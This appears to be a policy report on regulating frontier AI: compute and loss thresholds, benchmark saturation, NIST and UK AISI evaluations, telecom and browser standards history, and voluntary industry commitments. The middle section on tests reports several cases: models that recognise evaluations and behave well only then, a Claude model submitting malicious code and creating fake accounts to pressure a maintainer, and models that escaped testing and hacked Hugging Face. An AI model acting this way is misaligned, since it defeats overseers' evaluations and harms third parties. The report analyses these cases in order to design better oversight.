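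Direct evidence that the threshold had begun to miss leading models appeared in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year used under 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, also quotes that "in many cases they used considerably less" and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The models therefore seem to fall below the threshold even under California's broad way of counting.

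The largest Claude models could still be above the threshold, as a reply to that post argues. A developer needs only one such model to count as a frontier developer under the California law, so Anthropic may well remain covered. A rival that reached the same capability without ever training a model above the threshold would not be covered. There is no sign that Anthropic kept its training runs small to avoid the law, and developers have reason to want cheaper training anyway.

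### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using training compute to decide which models deserve a closer look. It argues that crossing a threshold should lead to a notification, an evaluation or a risk assessment, and that the results can inform which safeguards the developer needs. It also argues that regulators should update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

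The first-filter argument works well when the filter catches a harmless model. The developer loses some time and money on an evaluation, but the evaluation can correct the mistake. A dangerous model that the filter misses gets no such evaluation, so the mistake stands. Cheaper compute mostly causes harmless models to be caught, while better efficiency mostly causes dangerous ones to be missed. The argument therefore gets weaker as efficiency improves, unless the regulator learns about small but capable models some other way.

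Compute thresholds have practical advantages that the alternatives lack. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an outsider can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. The thresholds also exempt most small firms, at least for a few years. Any replacement would need similar advantages, which the most prominent recent proposal does not easily provide.

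In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Its advantage over compute is that it falls when developers find more efficient methods as well as when they buy more chips.

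Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks. Loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The table compares four OpenAI models on loss and on a general capability index, based on figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
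| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below two of the others. A loss limit just under 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

A developer can also change its loss figure by altering the training mix or the format of the evaluation. A limit on loss would encourage developers to put their effort into the next stage, reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. People have avoided limits on one input in a similar way before, when buyers who could not import a fast computer linked several slow ones. Anthropic wants to track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more directly related to the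 danger than a count of operations, but harder to measure.

### Why capability tests wear out

An alternative is to test what a model can do, as the classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is meant to. Tests of physical products can stay useful for decades. The test for child-resistant packaging still works because toddlers haven't become better at opening bottles. AI models, however, improve every year, and their training data may include the test.

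A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. It saturates when leading models do so well that the score no longer distinguishes between them. Ho and colleagues observe that most AI benchmarks do so within years or even months of their introduction. Their statistical framework helps to explain why. In a simplified version, a model has a capability C, a benchmark has a difficulty D, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

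**score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))**

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability rises by 2, it scores 88%. Another rise of 2 takes it to 98%, and another to 99.8%. The last improvement is as large as the first but raises the score by less than two points, a difference that a few errors in the answer key could hide. Scores change just as little near 0%, so a very hard benchmark cannot distinguish between weak models.

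Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, show how quickly models can improve. In the January 2025 paper that introduced the test, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model could use tools, which may account for some of the rise. If a regulator in early 2025 had required extra scrutiny for any model that scored above 50%, no model at the time would have come close to that threshold, but a leading model would have been well above it less than two years later.

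Scores on the exam still have some room to rise. Tests that measure long tasks have the same problem, which is more surprising because they were meant to last. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task a model can finish half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *My picture of the present in AI* describes METR's older benchmark as mostly saturated. Measuring longer tasks would require finding or inventing work that takes people days, and paying people to do it for comparison.

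In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score is the reassuring result. Once such a test saturates and every new model scores high, the regulator can no longer use it to clear any of them. The regulator can then treat them all as dangerous, which may be right but requires more evidence, or raise the trigger until some models pass again. Raising it would look like an ordinary update even if the danger had not changed.

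A benchmark score can also rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Questions from a public benchmark spread across the internet and end up in training data, and a developer may choose training tasks that resemble the benchmark without copying any. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested models on more than a thousand new problems written in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several families of models showed signs of having learned the old set too well. The strongest models showed little sign of this. Training towards the test is therefore avoidable, but a regulator looking only at scores on the public benchmark could not tell which models had done it.

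### Models that recognise a test

Testers of physical products have faced a similar problem. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect the standard emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls properly during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The emissions limit was still sensible, but the test results no longer reflected what the cars emitted on the road.

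Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software on purpose. A language model can recognise a test without anyone intending it to, because test scenarios often look artificial. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises a test could behave differently because of it, though it won't necessarily do so.

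In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone cannot show whether the models became safer or just better at recognizing tests and behaving well during them.

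A model that behaves well because it recognises the test gets the same result as a safe model. Unlike saturation, this problem does not show up in the scores, so a regulator may keep trusting a test that has stopped working.

### What NIST and the UK AI Security Institute propose

In July 2026 NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Using data that developers have never seen directly addresses the problem of training towards the test, but the data has to stay unseen. If evaluators send the questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer could in principle record them, so NIST will probably need contracts, secure facilities or a steady supply of new questions. Private data also doesn't stop a benchmark from saturating, and a model may recognise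 a private test as easily as a public one.

The draft that NIST opened for comment on 24 November covers uplift studies, which typically give some people access to an AI system and compare them with people who lack it. Because these studies measure how people perform, their results stay meaningful after models have saturated the written questions on the same subject. If novices with the model do no better than novices without it, that is useful evidence even if the model scores highly on other tests. But recruiting people and waiting for them to finish takes time, which increases E, the delay before a rating appears.

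The UK institute has worked more on making evaluations comparable. In July it announced the first best-practice guidance from an international network of public evaluators, whose members also discussed open problems in testing AI agents (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In September the institute described a joint effort with EvalEval, a coalition of evaluation researchers, to make benchmark results reproducible (Ghosh, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*, 2026). Its October technical guidance addresses gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

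A threshold depends on reproducible test results. Suppose a rule applies to models that score above 60%, and a model scores 55% in one laboratory and 65% in another because the second allowed more attempts. The developer would prefer the first laboratory. Agreed test settings would remove that choice, but they could become outdated if customers start giving models more time and better tools than the laboratories do.

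Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on one scale, linking the benchmarks through models that have been tested on several of them. A rule could set its threshold on that scale, and testers could then replace a benchmark that has become too easy with a harder one without setting a new threshold. But a general scale may miss a narrow danger, because a model with an average overall score could still be unusually good at designing pathogens.

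### The withdrawal of HAWK

New AI capability can also undermine standards outside AI. HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software comes from the right sender. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that one researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview had found in 60 hours. The model usage cost about $100,000 (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*).

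The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. A key meant to provide 128 bits of security would provide only 64, so breaking it would take 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

Two years without a successful attack on HAWK had been good evidence of its security when only human specialists were looking for one. That evidence became much weaker once a model could do the search at a cost of $100,000, even though HAWK itself had not changed. The same doubt applies to any design whose safety case depends on experts having failed to break it. Reviewers can attack old designs again with each new generation of models, which is cheaper than it used to be.

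HAWK is an encouraging case in some respects. The review was still open, nobody had deployed the scheme, and other experts could check the attack for themselves. No committee had to argue about whether the design was dangerous enough to withdraw. Evidence about an AI model's safety is rarely so clear, and the model may already have millions of users by the time anyone finds it.

### Fixed numbers, updatable thresholds and outcomes

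Rule-makers can choose how closely a rule tracks the danger. They can set a fixed numerical threshold, set one that somebody can update, or describe the harmful outcome and require developers to show that their models avoid it.

| Type of rule | Certainty for the developer | Cost of applying it | Room for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, such as 10^26 operations | High, and known before training | Low | Staying just under the line, or improving what the number does not count |
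| Updatable threshold | High until the next revision | Moderate, with regular reviews | Lobbying over the update, or delaying it |
| Outcome-based rule, such as no real help with a pathogen | Low until testing ends | High | Choosing favourable tests, or hiding a model's ability |

A fixed numerical threshold is easiest to defend when it only has to work for a short time or when a mistake would do little harm. It lets a developer know for certain whether the rule applies to a model, but an exempt model is not necessarily safe. As efficiency improves, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold.

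Outcome-based rules do not become obsolete in the same way, since real help with a pathogen is as harmful in 2030 as in 2026. But somebody still has to test for the outcome, so the problems of saturation and recognition remain. Such rules also give more discretion to whoever chooses the test. Waiting for real incidents avoids these problems but lets harm happen first. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it only after the company's own models escaped from testing and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

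Updatable thresholds look like the best compromise for deciding which models to examine, provided that the rules specify how they will be updated. One option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of that run would capture about 14 to 16 models a year, and that this number would grow far less than under a fixed threshold. That would keep the number of reviews manageable. But a model considered dangerous last year could fall outside the rule as soon as somebody trained a much larger one, and regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

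California instead requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions in SB 53 each year and report to the legislature. The department's criteria favour definitions that let developers know early whether the law covers them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. These aims are sensible, but they all favour a compute threshold over a capability test. It could help to add a second trigger that requires review of a model below the compute threshold if it reaches a certain level on tests run by someone other than its developer. Publishing that level would let developers plan for it.

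Reviews also have to cover every place where a number appears. When the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the computer rules in 2006, it found a figure of 500 MTOPS from the mid-1990s in a provision on how officials handled licence applications. The government had raised the main limit several times since then but had overlooked this figure each time. By 2006, the figure was less than a tenth of the speed of an ordinary desktop computer.

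## What a dominant vendor changes

A firm that controls something its industry needs can announce a technical standard, set a deadline and refuse to deal with anyone who ignores it. This avoids much of the delay of committees and government laboratories, but it leaves the choice of standard to a firm with its own products to protect.

### Cheerful and reluctant leaders

A leader can end deadlocks, and Farrell and Simcoe point out that it may also pay much of the cost of a large technical change because it will collect much of the benefit. But a leader may not want a shared standard. *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services* (Besen and Saloner, 1988) distinguishes a "cheerful" leader, which promotes its technology as the industry's standard, from a "reluctant" one, which tries to stop rivals from making compatible products. IBM was a cheerful leader with its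 personal computer, while the software company Ashton-Tate was a reluctant one with the language of its dBase database program, which its chairman called proprietary and promised to protect vigorously.

A dominant vendor can profit from keeping its product incompatible with its rivals' products. Suppose an established product is worth 5 to a user by itself and its network of other users adds 10, while a newcomer's product is worth 7. If the two are incompatible, the first user to switch gives up 15 for 7, so the established firm can charge up to 8 more than the newcomer and keep its customers. If they are compatible, users of either product get the full 10 from the network, and the established firm has to charge 2 less than the newcomer. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, find that incompatibility is often more profitable, especially for dominant firms, even when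 it is inefficient. They conclude that firms probably seek it too often.

### When a platform owner has reason to be open

Economists also have an argument for trusting the leader when it owns a platform, which is a product that others build on, such as a telephone network or an operating system. Customers will pay more for a platform if its complements, the products they use with it, are good and cheap, so the owner has reason to organise the supply of complements efficiently. Farrell and Weiser named this argument ICE in 2003, for "internalizing complementary externalities", and Farrell and Simcoe summarise it and its exceptions.

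An example that Besen and Saloner take from Ordover and Willig, put here in terms of telephones, illustrates both the argument and its most important exception. Suppose a line costs the telephone company 10 to supply, a telephone costs anyone 5 to make, and customers will pay 25 for the two together. The company can charge 20 for the line, let rivals sell telephones at 5, and earn 10 per customer, the same as it would earn by selling both. If rivals learn to make telephones for 4, the company can charge 21 for the line and earn 11, so it should welcome them.

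Suppose a regulator caps the price of the line at 12. The company earns only 2 while rivals sell telephones at 5, but if it shuts them out, it can charge 13 for a telephone and earn 10 again. The cap is meant to protect customers, but it gives the company a reason to exclude its competitors.

Farrell and Simcoe list other exceptions. Control over complements can help an owner charge heavy users more, for example through a high markup on every extra telephone. An owner may also limit access if it has a large installed base or fears that independent complements will strengthen a competing platform. Microsoft faced that threat in the 1990s from Netscape's browser and the Java programming language, which could have let users and developers move away from Windows. A US court found that Microsoft had used illegal tactics against both. These exceptions make it hard to tell in practice whether an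 owner's policy is efficient.

By this argument, a platform owner would often be willing to screen complementary products for safety, because dangerous ones make the platform less attractive. There is less reason to expect the same care with the platform itself. A reluctant leader can also use safety as an excuse to ban a device, since outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is really dangerous.

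### Market share and lead in the adoption rule

The adoption rule for safety standards assumes two equal developers. Each adopts a standard if its own benefit plus any reward, minus the cost, exceeds the delay times the value of a month's lead (b + s − c > d × v). A dominant firm may differ from its rivals in two ways, which add three quantities to the rule.

- m is the firm's share of the market.
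- h is the loss to the whole industry from an accident that the standard would prevent, for example because frightened customers stop buying from everyone.
- g is the firm's lead over its nearest rival, in months.

If each firm bears the industry's loss in proportion to its market share, a firm adopts when:

**b + m × h + s − c > (d − g) × v**

If the lead is longer than the delay, the right-hand side is zero. The table uses the earlier figures: b = 5, c = 2, s = 0, a two-week delay, and a value of 10 for a month's lead. The industry's loss, h, is 10, so a firm with 10% of the market bears 1 and a firm with 60% bears 6.

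| Developer | Net gain from adopting | Cost of the delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% share, no lead | 4 | 5 | Refuses |
| 60% share, no lead | 9 | 5 | Adopts |
| 10% share, one-month lead | 4 | 0 | Adopts |

In this example, a firm without a lead adopts if it has more than 20% of the market. If the delay is a full month, its cost doubles to 10, and a firm needs more than 70%. The pattern is similar in committees, where Besen and Saloner note that the firms with the most to gain may pay for a standard while smaller ones benefit without paying. The economist Mancur Olson called this "the exploitation of the great by the small".

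Both additions probably overstate the leader's incentive to adopt a standard. The lead term assumes that customers leave only while a rival has the better product. If every month in front earns a premium, the leader still loses part of that premium by delaying. A firm whose customers are locked in may also lose few of them after an accident, so it may bear less than its share of h. Neither term covers harm to outsiders, so an accident that costs the industry 10 and the public 1,000 counts as a loss of 10, even for a monopolist.

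The share term also applies to accidents that rivals cause. A firm with 60% of the market saves 6 if a test prevents a small rival's accident, and it pays nothing if only the rival has to take the test. A leader may therefore be more eager to impose a safety standard on others than to adopt one itself.

### AT&T and the Carterfone

AT&T spent decades arguing that other firms' equipment endangered its network. Its tariff, the published terms of its service, banned customers from attaching any device the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T applied the ban even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fastened to the mouthpiece and shut out noise. In 1956 a federal appeals court ruled that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". AT&T rewrote the tariff but kept a ban on devices that linked its network to other systems.

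The Carterfone, one of these, let a person on a two-way radio talk to a person on the telephone. An operator placed the telephone handset in a cradle, and the device switched the radio transmitter on whenever the telephone caller spoke. It had no electrical connection to the network. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, had sold about 3,500 by 1966. When AT&T cut off customers who used it, Carter filed an antitrust suit, and the court referred the question to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

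AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the network because it was responsible for the whole. It said that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and that the makers of this equipment would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both points. AT&T's tariff banned harmless devices along with harmful ones, and the company had not shown that it needed to do so to protect the network. The company could still set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved. Owners of outdated devices would then have to rebuild them or stop using them.

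The decision shifted the burden of proof. The Supreme Court of California later read it to mean that a telephone company had to show actual or probable harm, not just possible harm.

### From a veto to a technical standard

AT&T replaced its ban with a milder restriction. From January 1969 customers could connect their own equipment, but only through a protective device that the telephone company supplied and charged for. The FCC dismissed requests to suspend or formally investigate the new tariffs.

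The economic historian Peter Temin, in *Did regulation keep pace with technology?*, describes the AT&T committee that recommended the protective devices as working in a crisis atmosphere, with little data about possible harm. Outside equipment had already run on AT&T's network for years without evident trouble, including on military bases and at television networks. Temin still regards the devices as AT&T's first opening to competition, and thinks its main mistake was to charge for them. An internal AT&T report that later came up in court called the requirement a redundant and artificial barrier.

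Regulators then disagreed about the evidence. In April 1973 state regulators reported on 1,523 cases of trouble and concluded that customers' own equipment had harmed telephone service. They had to get their data from AT&T. Five weeks later the FCC found no "statistically meaningful differences" between that equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*. The FCC's comparison was more useful, because a count of faults in customers' equipment means little without knowing how often AT&T's telephones caused the same faults.

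In October 1975 the FCC adopted 112 pages of procedures and technical specifications, which became Part 68 of its rules. Once a manufacturer had registered a model that met them, customers could plug it in without a protective device. The rules also covered equipment that the telephone companies supplied themselves, so AT&T could no longer make competitors meet requirements that its own telephones did not have to meet. Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme, but the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld it in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal later that year, more than nine years after the Carterfone decision.

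The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) lists the four harms that the rules are meant to prevent:

- electrical hazards to telephone workers
- damage to the telephone company's equipment
- malfunctions in its billing equipment
- worse service for people other than the user and the other party to the call

A telephone with terrible sound could meet the standard. Manufacturers did not have to comply, but telephone companies had to connect any equipment that complied, and unregistered equipment was hard to sell. The right to connect therefore worked like the reward s in the adoption rule. AT&T and the other carriers still influenced the standard. Hardly anyone else had the expertise, so the FCC based its first version largely on the carriers' internal specifications.

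CERRE's *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026) explains that anyone who forces a platform open has to decide where to grant access, to whom, on what technical and commercial terms, and at what price. Part 68 was clear on these points. Any manufacturer's equipment could connect at the customer's end of the line if it avoided the four harms, and the manufacturer's customers no longer had to pay for a protective device.

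The standard took hold. AT&T had to accept equipment it would have refused, and by 1986 it supplied only about 36% of handsets, according to Besen and Saloner. But the FCC could not amend Part 68 fast enough for some new technologies, such as DSL modems, and had to grant waivers. In 2000 it proposed to keep the four harms in its rules and let industry bodies write the detailed criteria. This division makes sense for a fast-moving field because the harms change much more slowly than the equipment.

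### IBM's interfaces

IBM was as dominant in mainframe computers as AT&T was in telephones, but no regulator approved its terms. It decided how other firms' equipment connected to its machines, and it favoured or opposed shared standards depending on what it stood to lose. According to research cited by Besen and Saloner, IBM would not accept the 1960 specifications for COBOL, a business programming language, because a common language would have exposed it to more competition. In 1969 the US government sued IBM, partly for allegedly making it difficult for competitors' peripherals, such as disk drives, to work with its mainframes. The government dropped the case in 1982.

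In the 1980s, the major European computer makers joined Digital Equipment and Sperry in X/Open, a coalition to compete with IBM. It promoted a common version of the Unix operating system that would let programs run on any member's machines, and hoped to establish it before IBM could set a de facto standard for minicomputers. Customers had some power too. IBM and other American vendors were reluctant to adopt X.400, an email standard that would have made it easy to change supplier, but strong demand in Europe apparently forced them to support it there.

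IBM's experience with the personal computer gave later platform owners good reason to be wary of opening their designs to competitors. IBM bought the operating system from Microsoft and the processor from Intel, and willingly let both sell to other computer makers. The design became the industry's standard, but IBM lost control of it. Between 1984 and 1992, the combined market share of IBM and Apple fell from 52.5% to 21.4%.

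IBM's RACF rating showed that the company had left out a protection that a competing product included. The share term alone would have predicted that IBM's size would make it a leader in safety, but a large firm can still decide that the cost of a protection, c, is too high.

### How Chrome made Certificate Transparency binding

Google's Chrome browser is a clearer example of a dominant vendor spreading a safety standard. Browsers check a website's identity using certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. Any authority could issue a certificate for any website, so one careless issuer put every site at risk. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and obtained a false certificate for google.com, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran.

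Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each certificate to public logs, which nobody can alter without leaving evidence, and each log returns a signed receipt. The browser checks for these receipts before trusting the certificate. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they did not request. The IETF published the design in 2013, but only as an experimental document.

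Chrome made it binding in stages. From 2015 it required receipts for "extended validation" certificates, which involve the most thorough identity checks. Later that year the logs showed that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission, and Google began requiring receipts for all of Symantec's new certificates. In 2016 Google announced that every authority would have to do the same by October 2017, then extended the deadline to the end of April 2018.

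By then Chrome accounted for roughly 60% of web browsing. Most visitors to a website with a new certificate but no receipts would have seen a security warning, and an authority that sold such certificates would soon have lost its customers. Apple introduced a similar requirement later in 2018. Firefox, which had far fewer users, did not follow until 2025.

Few safety standards have such favourable conditions. The reward for complying was access to most of the web's users, and logging was cheap and caused almost no delay. Chrome could check a receipt in an instant, and the authorities bore most of the cost. Google had also been a victim of the problem. But it was not a neutral regulator, because it ran some of the logs itself. Until 2022, Chrome's policy required a receipt from at least one Google log, so every authority depended on Google even though the system was designed to reduce trust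 in any single company.

### Whether AI has a dominant vendor

Some layers of the AI industry are much more concentrated than others, though no company has Chrome's position across the whole industry. For each layer, the table lists safety standards that a leader could plausibly impose, and who could impose one on the leader.

| Layer | Standard a leader could impose on others | Who could impose one on the leader |
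|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips that confirm their location or keep a secure record of large training runs | Governments, through export licences; the largest buyers; the factories that make the chips |
| Cloud | Identity checks on large customers, and an outside test report before hosting a frontier model | Governments; chip suppliers; large business customers |
| Models | Identity checks and activity logs for firms that build on the model | Governments; cloud providers; app stores; large customers |
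| Distribution | A valid test certificate for every AI app | Governments, including competition authorities |

The chip market comes closest to having a dominant vendor. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Revenue somewhat overstates Nvidia's position, because Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres. In China, DeepSeek says Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

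By the adoption rule, Nvidia has better incentives than most. It sells to many competing developers, so it would lose little from a month's delay to one model but a great deal from an accident that frightened customers away from AI. But it might lose sales if its conditions drove buyers to other chips. A chip also cannot detect whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, so Nvidia could help enforce a rule about where chips are or how much computing a training run uses, but not one about what a model can do.

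The cloud market has several leaders. In mid-2025 Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share at about 30%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. If Amazon alone demanded an outside test report, a developer could move to one of the others. If all three made the demand together, they would have power like Chrome's, though competition authorities might object. The three providers also have interests in the outcome, since Google and Microsoft build their own models, Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A cloud provider that tested only its competitors' models would be repeating AT&T's mistake. The remedy, as in Part 68, is to apply the same published test to the provider's own models.

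Model developers have the least power over one another. The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index (Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), so g between the two companies is close to zero and the lead term gives neither much reason to accept a delay. Each company can set terms for the businesses that build on its models but not for the other company, and each can rewrite its promises about its own conduct.

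The lead over open-weight models is longer. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average, and the best of them were still some months behind in late 2026. A closed developer could therefore spend 30 days on a government review and probably stay ahead of open-weight models, but not of its nearest closed competitor. Open-weight models also limit what anyone else can impose, because users can run them on their own machines, without an account that a developer or cloud provider could close.

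Apple and Google run the app stores for nearly all smartphones outside China. They already review apps before listing them, so they could check for a test certificate much as Chrome checks for a receipt. This would suit standards for consumer products, such as protections for children. It would do less to stop people from using models for hacking or weapons, because they can reach the same models through a website or an API. Google would also be judging apps that compete with its own assistant, and the EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how large platforms may treat such competitors.

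App stores and cloud providers would face the same limit as MCP, since they could check a certificate far more easily than the testing behind it. If they accepted certificates from any laboratory, developers could choose the most lenient laboratory.

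## Voluntary commitments by AI developers

Most safety rules for frontier models are ones that developers wrote for themselves, because no leading developer can impose a standard on its closest rivals. A company can adopt these rules quickly, and later change them, because it needs no outside approval. Other industries wrote their own rules long before AI companies did. The American chemical industry is a particularly useful example because researchers could check its promises against ten years of pollution data.

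### What a firm gains from a promise

Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* compares a voluntary standard to a club. Members do something useful for the public at their own expense, and in return they can use the club's name. A factory could do the same work without joining, but neighbours and regulators would have less reason to believe its claims because they cannot see most of what happens inside. The club's good name is part of the reward s in the adoption rule.

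AI developers have further reasons to make promises. Promises can help them compete for researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points to a recent series of resignations from leading developers over safety. Promises can also influence later law, because legislators and courts often start from what firms already do. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, note that following an accepted standard may help a firm show in court that it took reasonable care. An industry that seems to be regulating itself may also avoid stricter rules.

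A firm that does little to keep its promise can enjoy many of the same benefits as one that keeps it. Suppose outsiders who could tell two firms apart would value the careful one's reputation at 10 and the careless one's at 2. If both join the club and its badge makes them look alike, outsiders value each at 6, so the careless firm gains 4 at the careful firm's expense. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call this a "smoke screen". They add that membership is a form of insurance, since a firm can say after an accident that it followed accepted practice. This insurance is worth most to the firms most likely to have accidents.

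Careful firms may still join a voluntary commitment because the public tends to blame a whole industry for one company's accident. King and Lenox give the example of Du Pont, which had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it could gain from improving that reputation even if smaller firms did nothing. A dominant AI developer could have the same motive, as the market share term in the adoption rule suggests.

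### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's trade association launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, when the industry was deeply unpopular. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

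The codes listed actions for companies to take but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for falling short, and antitrust law limited how far it could punish one.

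King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that figure.

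Larger firms, better-known firms, and firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. A second analysis, which compared each firm with itself over time, found no significant difference, but its estimate relied on only the few firms that joined or left during those years.

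Members look even worse when each group is compared with its own record before the programme. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing outsiders' attention to them.

Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study also covered only toxic emissions, not worker accidents or supplier safety. Even so, it shows how easily companies can credit a voluntary programme for a general trend. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that Responsible Care had not caused.

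Self-regulation seems to have worked better in American nuclear power. The industry's safety institute had fewer members, who competed less with one another, and it was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

### ISO 14001 and outside audits

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it specifies procedures rather than pollution limits and accepts firms with poor records. But ISO strongly encourages members to have an outside auditor certify them. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

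Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 US facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They found that certified facilities complied better with government regulations than they would have without joining, after allowing for their past records and the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to join. A companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, covered more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, studied makers of transport equipment and concluded that the standard could help reduce on-site pollution at large firms, but that other incentives or regulation might be necessary for small firms and for pollution sent elsewhere.

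Potoski and Prakash favour outside audits as the explanation for the difference, but a later direct test showed that audits do not guarantee better results. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents either. This may be because an auditor of a management system checks whether a company has a procedure for reducing pollution, not whether pollution has fallen.

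According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that effective programmes check compliance impartially, have a forum for changing the rules, and use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

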